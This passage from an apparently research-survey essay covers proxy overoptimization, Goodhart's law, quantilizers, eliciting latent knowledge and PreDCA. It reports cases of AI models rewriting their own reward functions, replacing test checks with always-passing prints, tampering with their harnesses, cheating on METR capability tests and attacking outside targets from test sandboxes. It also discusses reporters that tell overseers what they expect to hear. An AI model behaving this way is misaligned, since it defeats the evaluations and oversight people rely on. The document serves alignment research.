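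*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* moves five of the gridworld problems into written scenarios about office work, such as a database migration and a compliance review. These scenarios are more realistic than the grids but have the same safety problems, so they add few new possible failures.

Coding environments can give a model access to the process that computes its reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of cases, and further training reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it. According to the review, such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

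In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model has permission to edit the program that tests its code, and during training it learns to replace the real checks with print statements that always pass. The permission is there so that researchers can study this failure. The paper doesn't claim that companies set up their systems this way, and says that restricting the permission would generally be the simpler fix.

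These tests have begun to include successors. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that repeatedly modify their own harness, the software that surrounds the model. Later versions inherit the changes, so tampering can persist and accumulate. This failure can't occur in a test that resets the world after every run, however many runs it includes.

Even a realistic evaluation depends on the assumption that the agents stay inside it, which was false in one set of cybersecurity tests. In August 2026, the research nonprofit METR reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face during these tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes using an unsanctioned channel.

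## Proxy objectives under increasing optimization

Even when an environment contains an exploit, a tester who samples a few options may never see it, while an agent that searches harder finds it almost every time. Suppose an agent ranks options by a *proxy objective*, a score that stands in for what its designers want. One option in a million is an exploit, which means that it is harmful but scores above all the others. In *best-of-n* sampling, the agent draws $n$ options at random and takes the one with the highest score. It therefore chooses the exploit whenever it has drawn it at least once, which has probability

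$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n.$$

| Options drawn | Probability that the agent chooses the exploit |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Suppose a proxy overrates one option in a million, the exploit, by 1,000 points and scores every other option correctly. Its average error is only 0.001 points, and a tester who inspects 1,000 random options has a 99.9% chance of missing the exploit. But an agent that picks the highest-scoring of ten million random options will almost always choose it.

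Extra search does little harm if the proxy's error is small for every option the agent could choose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if the proxy score $M$ and the true value $G$ never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the option with the highest score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. This is because the score can be at most $\varepsilon$ too low for the best option and at most $\varepsilon$ too high for the chosen one. A small error on the tested options doesn't establish this bound.

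The bound must also hold for whole policies, because an agent may be able to collect a small error repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either pursue a final goal or stay at a stepping stone towards it. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points but the agent can reach it only once in 1,000 steps, averaging 0.1 points per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives 5 points per step at the stepping stone, the agent stays there forever and never reaches the goal. The error is a twentieth of the goal's value, but 50 times the highest average true reward the agent could earn per step.

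### Variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only noise. If $M=G+X$, where $X$ is an error independent of $G$, then selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. When $G$ and $X$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. High scores overestimate value, but options with higher scores are still better on average, so extra optimization is harmless. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height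 alone, and describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for the noise.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between the score and the true value fails. Suppose the score is $x$ and the true value is $x-x^2/100$. If all the data lie between 0 and 5, the two differ by at most 0.25, and a tester may well mistake the difference for noise. The true value peaks at $x=50$ and falls back to 0 at $x=100$. An optimizer that can reach $x=200$ gets a score of 200 and a true value of −200.

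*Causal* Goodhart occurs when people's actions change how the measure relates to the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades doesn't help them learn, even if grades used to reflect learning. Building many windmills on a windy site may slow the wind enough that the measurements used to choose the site no longer hold.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward. The warehouse robot that unplugs its alarm is another example, as is an agent that tampers with its reward channel.

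### Objectives that omit something

A proxy can be dangerous because it omits something people value, even if it perfectly measures everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources to divide among several attributes that people value. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. No attribute can fall below 0, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

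| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization raises true utility at first, because diversity and well-being are plentiful. Later it undoes the gains, and true utility falls by almost 2 points as the proxy rises by its last 0.14 points.

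The theorem generalizes this. For any level of utility $u$, however low, a robot that fully optimizes the proxy drives true utility to $u$ or below if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that utility and the proxy are continuous and increase with each attribute they include, and that raising any attribute uses up resources. It also assumes that the possible states worth at least $u$ form a *compact* set, which roughly means that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

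The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least $u$, which exists by compactness. The robot can raise that score further by taking a little from an omitted attribute and spending it on one in the proxy. The highest scores therefore belong to states worth less than $u$. In the example, the loss stops at 14.14 because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. A loss can be catastrophic only if an omitted attribute can become very bad.

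Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe when optimization is safe. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy assigns the others the same value that people do, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Impact penalties are meant to keep the omitted attributes constant, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to implement robustly.

Alternatively, people can replace the proxy at regular intervals. This works if the proxy covers the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use, and if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to respond. In the example, people would let the system pursue revenue and engagement until all four attributes reached 5, and then stop it. This requires a robot that lets people change its objective or switch it off.

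### Rare errors of enormous size

Companies often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they usually penalize the new policy $P$ for moving away from the original policy $Q$. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*,

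$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is 0 when the policies are identical.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty can fail if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If this probability is $1/x^2$, for example, an error above a billion has probability $10^{-18}$ under the original policy. Now suppose a new policy copies the original one, except that once in a million answers it gives an answer with an error that large. Its average score rises by at least 1,000, but its KL divergence from the original policy is less than 0.00003, and its answers are almost never better. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average score by 1,000 through errors alone would require a KL divergence of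 at least 500,000.

More generally, if the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the true value is light-tailed, the gain in true value approaches zero as the limit does. The proof assumes that the score depends only on the finished text, as it usually does in RLHF, but does not require the error to be independent of the true value. Training may not find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the score and the KL divergence would grow.

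They also prove that more optimization is better under some conditions. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. But they say independence seems to fail in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalization that doesn't assume independence.

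Optimizing a proxy can be worse than useless when its errors have heavy tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a case in which the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true value, and the correlation between score and true value becomes negative among the top scores. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that one of the models overrated. If 1% of answers used the best text they found, KL divergence would rise by 13.35 units and the average score by only about 0.02. This suggests but doesn't prove that the errors were light-tailed too, and later reward models may differ.

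### Reward models from 2022 to 2026

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how fast a real proxy stops tracking the true objective as it is optimized. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgments, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model and trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

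With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so if the gold score peaked at $n=55$, it would lose all its gain by about $n=490{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$.

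The gold score declined less with larger proxies, and more training data helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. They attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't explain the decline, because it never makes the gold score fall. Their gold model can't capture cases where people's judgments differ from what those people want.

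Similar behaviour also appears in some training methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic in $d$, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$, fits about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

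In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-$n$ with up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation with labels that matched the gold model exactly and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log N$ fitted about as well.

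Either way, data buys safety from overoptimization slowly. Increasing $N$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log N}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the average gain in a simplified model where the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pN)\}}.$$

$K$ is the limit on KL divergence, and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the bound stops rising, however hard the system optimizes.

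Their proof also includes a case where extra optimization does no harm on average. If the proxy equals the expected true reward given all the data, then expected proxy reward equals expected true reward for every policy that relies on those data. A designer would need correct prior probabilities to build such a proxy.

### Cheating in a capability test

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could manipulate the proxy. By 2026, models could exploit the tests that researchers used to measure them. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The proxy here is passing a task's checks, and the target is solving the task as intended.

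METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

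| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the highest estimate is far outside that range. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any cheating attempt it missed would count as a success. METR also said that its prompts and task instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

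These figures show that the choice between a proxy and its target can change a capability estimate by a factor of more than 20. The highest estimate is hard to accept as a measure of real ability, because METR believed from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The figures don't show how cheating changes as optimization increases, because METR tested one finished model.

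### Limiting the search with quantilizers

Designers can limit how hard the agent optimizes the proxy instead of making the proxy safe to maximize. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed agents called *quantilizers* for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and might crash the market because its objective doesn't account for crashes.

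A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* $D$ over actions, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks the actions by proxy score and samples from the top fraction $q$ of $D$, keeping their relative probabilities. If $q$ is 1%, the top actions had a total probability of 0.01 and now have a total of 1, so each becomes 100 times as likely. The remaining actions get probability 0. For every action $a$, the new probability $Q(a)$ therefore satisfies

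$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

If each action has a hidden cost $c(a)\ge 0$, multiplying by the cost and adding up gives

$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)c(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)c(a)=\frac{E_D[c]}{q}.$$

In the opening example, the exploit has a base probability of one in a million. With $q=1\%$, the quantilizer chooses it with probability 0.01%, the same as best-of-100. With $q$ equal to one in a million, it always chooses the exploit.

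The bound also rules out the kind of policy that the KL penalty allowed. The policy in that example made an extreme error a trillion times more likely, from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-6}$, whereas a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ can make it at most 100 times more likely. This limit holds even if the error is heavy-tailed, and it doesn't require knowing which actions are dangerous.

Wentworth hopes to find definitions that survive any amount of optimization pressure. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* presents quantilizers as an alternative. A quantilizer fails if $q$ is too small, but the theory defines how much optimization is too much.

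The quantilizer's safety then depends on the base distribution, which must make costly actions rare enough that their expected cost is still acceptable when multiplied by $1/q$. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to base it on human demonstrations: a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make. This reason does not apply to a base distribution that chooses at random among all possible plans. If the top-scoring 1% of the base distribution were all exploits, a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ would always choose an exploit.

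The cost bound also requires that any effects the proxy leaves out can only make an action worse. If some of these effects can be good, the good and bad may cancel out on average in the base distribution while the top-scoring actions are all harmful. A quantilizer also takes the risk again with each decision. If it has a 0.01% chance of choosing the exploit each time, it has a 63% chance of choosing it at least once in 10,000 independent decisions.

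A quantilizer also needs good actions not to be too rare. If only one plan in a billion under the base distribution would solve the problem, a quantilizer with $q=1\%$ would almost never choose it. To have a good chance of finding the plan, the designers would need a $q$ of around one in a billion. But the exploit from the opening example is a thousand times more common and scores higher, so it would then fill the whole top fraction.

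## Eliciting latent knowledge through builder–breaker exchanges

A quantilizer limits the search because nobody can tell from the score alone which plans are exploits. If the AI can tell, people could let it search freely and question it about each plan. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to answer such questions honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They then tested one training strategy after another in a builder–breaker exchange.

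### The diamond and the cameras

The toy environment is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI controls them. The core of the AI is a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating, as in Christiano's story about an AI that tampers with its cameras.

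More cameras might make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues feared that a capable enough system would get around them too. They preferred to use information the predictor already contains. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, it must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

The *reporter* is added to the predictor to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions. The *direct translator*, which is the reporter people want, finds the predictor's own representation of where the diamond is and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

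| What happens | Can people tell? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays where it is | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | yes | no | no |
| A thief takes it after faking the camera image | no | no | yes |

People can write reliable training answers only for cases like the first two rows, where the reporters agree. If someone defined honesty as "the reporter answers correctly whenever people can check", the human simulator would meet the definition without being honest, and the SmartVault could again score well by fooling the camera.

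### The rules of the exchange

The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor and the people in it reason. The builder says which reporter they hope the training will produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. If the builder can't defend the strategy, they need a new one.

Under the *worst-case rule*, the builder may not dismiss a test case as unrealistic, but may show that its details contradict each other or that the strategy would produce the honest reporter after all. Christiano and colleagues adopted the rule because they feared a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. They also thought it would speed up research, since a very simple case can rule out a strategy.

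The breaker is constrained too. In a valid counterexample, the reporter's answer must be unambiguously wrong, and the correct answer must be part of the model's latent knowledge. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake makes a good test case, but a thief replacing its atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could argue about whether it is still the same diamond. Christiano and colleagues also ignored reporters that answer correctly until 2022 and then say "banana", since they expected ordinary training techniques to prevent this. They therefore used some judgment about what training would plausibly produce, even under the worst-case rule.

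In the main test case, the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*. This is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others, together with the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. *Inference* means fixing the observed variables and calculating the probabilities of the rest. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for the contents of every point in space. A direct translator would search those points for the diamond and set the person's variable to match.

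Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't reason like this. The breaker may still assume it because people who reason this way are logically and physically possible, and a strategy meant to work in every case should work for them too. The assumption doesn't bind the builder, who describes strategies without mentioning Bayes nets. If real people have some ability that the simplified ones lack, the builder can point this out and demand a test case that includes it. A builder who wins with simplified people has won only that case, so the breaker can return with more complicated ones.

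### Better training data

The builder starts by training the reporter only on situations that people fully understand, hoping it will answer honestly elsewhere. The predictor already has to understand the scene, so translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. The breaker replies with the human simulator, which gives the same answers in training as an honest reporter. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator does better than the honest reporter because it copies them.

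The builder now needs correct answers to questions that an observer would get wrong. So a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and writes down what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator uses flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer is then wrong about what happened, while the direct translator is right.

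The breaker's new reporter still uses only human concepts but reasons with them as well as it can, so it checks all 100 flaws. It matches the operator's answers whenever the direct translator does. It fails when the vault exploits something no human understands, such as an unknown property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

To repair this, the builder has AI assistants do science and teach people the results, so that operators can plan and label more sophisticated tampering. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these assistants were honest. The breaker objects that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than science needs. For example, training an AI to explain why proteins fold as they do may take far more computation than training one only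 to predict their shapes. A solution to ELK is allowed only slightly more computation than training the original AI takes, so people may still know less than the AI when that limit is reached. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed person possible within the limit. A builder could win this round by showing that science can always match what gradient descent learns within this limit, but Christiano and colleagues didn't see how to show it.

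The builder next proposes that people adopt whatever Bayes net predicts the videos best, found by a search as efficient as gradient descent, and use it to operate the vault and answer questions. But the best net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People would then have an excellent model of the video but still couldn't tell from it whether the diamond is in the room, which is the problem they started with. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the concepts in such a model to human ones *ontology identification*. They weren't sure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

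### Penalties on the reporter

If both reporters give equally good answers in training, the builder can still try to favour one for how it works inside. The training process then minimizes

$$L(r)+\lambda C(r),$$

where $L(r)$ measures the errors of reporter $r$ on the training questions, $C(r)$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. When the errors are equal, the reporter with the smaller penalty wins.

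One candidate for $C$ is the reporter's complexity. A human simulator must contain a full model of human reasoning, while a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes 1 million numbers to specify. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the translator might take only 10,000, and the penalty would select it. The breaker therefore makes the predictor represent the world as molecules, then atoms, then fields. If each step makes the translation ten times as long, the translator needs 10 million numbers after three steps. The simulator still needs 1 million, because its size depends only on the human model, so the penalty now selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that physics has a limited number of layers, but think other mismatches could have the same effect.

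The builder can penalize computation instead. The simulator has to do inference in the whole human net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already calculated. The breaker responds with a predictor of $10^{13}$ variables in which almost any answer depends on many of them, so looking up an answer takes a lot of computation.

This counterexample also requires that the simulator's own inference be easy, which isn't obvious. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message. That example doesn't help the builder, since neither reporter could decrypt the message, but other questions may be hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out this possibility and considered it much more hopeful than anything in the earlier rounds.

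The builder can also penalize reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera, and the picture tears an hour later. The predictor represents the theft before it finishes predicting the video, so the direct translator can answer early. The human simulator needs the later prediction of the tear, because the tear determines what people will believe.

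The breaker's counterexample is a robber who fakes the image first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the fake is in place, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe therefore outputs "safe" before an honest reporter could answer.

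Christiano and colleagues tried two more penalties. One applies to reporters that work with many predictors. The builder proposes it because the direct translator is specific to one predictor, while the human simulator would work with any predictor that stores the video in the same way. The breaker then modifies the simulator to check for one particular predictor and output nonsense with any other. This check takes few parameters if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms under simple laws might.

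The other penalty is for inconsistency. People compare a reporter's answers about two nearly identical scenes and become suspicious if it reports tampering only in the one where tampering is visible. Christiano and colleagues argued that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, but said their argument was far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

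### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to take the builder's side. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning strategy had to withstand every known counterexample, so the breaker would need a new one. The rules listed nine features that a test case could combine, such as tampering so thorough that no later action could reveal it. Prizes started at $5,000. The maximum of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break.

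The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards to eight people. By the end of the contest, the centre had received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the maximum prize. The organizers said they made many fuzzy judgment calls and their standards differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest.

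They summarized about 90% of the submissions by family, each with its counterexample. The table gives the main ones.

| What the strategy rewards or requires | Why it can still produce a dishonest reporter |
| --- | --- |
| Answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses the state as a random seed to pick a world that fits the video |
| A reporter that is hard to adapt to predicting people | A human simulator can scramble its own workings |
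| Answers that help a second AI | The reporter hides information for that AI in its answers |
| Answers that change little when the predictor's state changes little | Inserting "not" into a stored sentence is a small change, so honest answers can jump too |
| Dependence on few parts of the predictor | It may take fewer parts to tell what people will believe than to tell what is true |
| A compressed state that doesn't reveal the video | The compression can itself simulate people and store their beliefs |
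| Plausible answers after someone alters the predictor's state | The reporter detects the alteration and simulates a person answering a hypothetical question |
| Small steps between reporters for successively stronger predictors | The predictor may adopt a new way of predicting, which is harder to translate than people are to simulate |

In most rows, the breaker adapts the human simulator to meet the new requirement. The contest rules had warned entrants about this tactic, in which the breaker assumes that the model learns whatever minimizes the training loss.

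The most common idea among the prize-winning entries was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI. The Alignment Research Center names 16 people or teams for it, more than for the other five prize-winning families combined. In a typical version, the second AI has to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, so an informative reporter scores well. A reporter can cheat by encoding the state in its choice of words. Entrants responded by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The breaker's next counterexample was a reporter that encodes the state in its answers about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. A builder can exclude questions about the moon, but people need to know whether someone has tampered with the camera, and that may be just as impossible to check.

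### The problem in 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this exchange into a theorem. It describes an AI's environment with a causal influence diagram, the tool that Everitt and colleagues applied to reward tampering. In the paper's example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same reports but can't see whether the sun was shining, so the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the reward. An honest AI gives its own best guess about the sunshine, but another AI might give whatever answer its evaluators would mark as correct.

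Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. This result makes the breaker's first reply precise. The contest rules already included advice that better data probably wouldn't be enough and that entrants would need to look inside the model. But the theorem doesn't establish how often such training produces an honest agent, and it doesn't apply to strategies that use the model's internal workings, such as the penalties on complexity and computation.

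Other researchers are looking for methods that work in practice. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on judgments from overseers of varying quality, each labelled with the overseer's quality. The model is then asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Some contest entries also labelled each training answer with the quality of its judge. The Alignment Research Center objected that a model may learn how people produced the labelled answers, and then behave badly when it gets a label that this process could never have produced. The objection seems to apply to asking for answers suited to an ideal evaluator too, if no such evaluator took part in the training.

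*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also cites experiments from 2022 in which researchers, without using labelled answers, found directions in a model's internal activity that carry information about what is true. This suggests that models often contain the knowledge ELK is meant to extract, but it doesn't show that a probe has found the model's own belief. Christiano and colleagues had warned in 2021 that someone looking for a "there is a diamond" neuron might find one that means "a person would think there is a diamond".

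ARC moved on to more basic questions. It released a paper on how to formalize the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason not to. ARC called formalizing this presumption an open problem central to its approach to ELK. According to *Returning to ARC*, a statement by its returning executive director, ARC now aims to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and use them to detect misalignment. It has also launched a contest for better ways to estimate the behaviour of simple networks with random weights. These networks are much simpler than the SmartVault's predictor, and a reporter for a system like that still seems a long way off.

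### Demski and Turner on the method

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski, who won one of the contest's prizes, describes the exchange as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, but Builder takes care not to reject good plans, while Breaker takes care not to accept bad ones. A helpful Breaker looks for the counterexample that eliminates the most plans at once. If Breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that suggests the plan is worth working out in more detail.

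By this standard the human simulator is an excellent counterexample, because it is a problem for any method that trains an AI with feedback. The feedback is always consistent with both the intended behavior and an exact model of how people give feedback, so the AI could learn either one. Demski considers a fix in which people also judge hypothetical situations, so they can penalize tampering before it happens. Breaker replies that the AI might then manipulate the people judging them.

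He also allows versions without the worst-case rule, in which Builder argues that a plan will probably work. Suppose Builder's plan needs at least one of several fair coins to land heads, and Breaker's counterexample is that they all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe. With a billion coins, Builder can safely ignore it. Breaker may still object with an improbable case if it suggests many similar cases whose combined probability is high enough to matter.

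Alex Turner, who worked on attainable utility preservation, complained in a comment that the exchange treats speculative dangers as established. His example is an AI that has learned by prediction and imitation and then gets a reward for approaching diamonds. Breaker says the AI may learn to pursue the reward signal instead of diamonds. Turner conjectures that the AI won't have a detailed model of its own training at that stage, so the first rewards may strengthen its concept of a diamond, which may then guide later learning. He would rather find out which training conditions make this true than give up on simple reinforcement learning. Researchers could locate the concepts that influence the AI's decisions before the rewards begin, then watch how training changes them.

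Demski replied that Builder can answer with such experiments and can also return to a rejected plan if the alternatives go badly. Turner agreed that this described the ideal exchange and said he had been criticizing the process as he remembered it in practice.

They still disagreed about how much an experiment would show. Demski doubted that results from today's systems would hold for much more capable ones. He argued that a large enough network might contain, from the start, a part that models the training process, so training would have to favour the diamond concept over that part. Turner replied that early training builds simple features first, and that Demski's argument would count equally against every possible loss function. Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process would basically solve his problem, but that nobody had found one.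 The ARC builder's complexity penalty depends on finding a similar measure.

Turner's objection seems right about the first round of the ELK exchange. The human simulator shows that training only on easy questions can't guarantee honesty, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it wasn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Researchers could investigate this by hiding some facts from the people who write the training answers while keeping a record of the truth themselves. The results would be good evidence about tampering that the researchers understand, but weaker evidence about an AI that fools the camera in a way nobody understands, because the researchers would have no true answers to compare with its reports.

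## PreDCA's definition of the user and the user's values

In 2022 Vanessa Kosoy outlined *Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance* (PreDCA), a protocol that gives an AI a mathematical definition of who its user is and what that user values. The AI pursues those values directly, whereas an AI that answered every question honestly would still leave people to judge its plans. A PreDCA agent infers the values from what the user did before the agent existed. Nobody sends it rewards, so it has no reward channel to tamper with.

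The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe. For each one, it takes four steps:

1. It works out which programs the universe is running and which of them are agents.
2. Among the agents, it looks for *precursors*, which could have prevented the AI from existing.
3. If any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis.
4. Otherwise, it decides which precursors are human and adopts a combination of their utility functions.

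The third step defends against *malign simulation hypotheses*. An AI that prefers simple explanations may believe that it is running inside someone's simulation, because a short description of the simulators may predict its sensor readings as well as a long description of the physical world and the AI's place in it. It may then act as the simulators would want, even if none exist. The simulators in such a hypothesis count as precursors, because they could have chosen not to run the simulation, so the AI should discard the hypothesis.

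### Which programs are running

Most formal agents describe the world in terms of their own actions and observations, which makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. An example is the hypothesis that a physical constant will double if every pixel in the agent's camera turns the same colour. This hypothesis is short for such an agent because pixels are among its basic inputs. A description in the language of physics would be very long, because it would have to specify which electrical signals count as those pixels.

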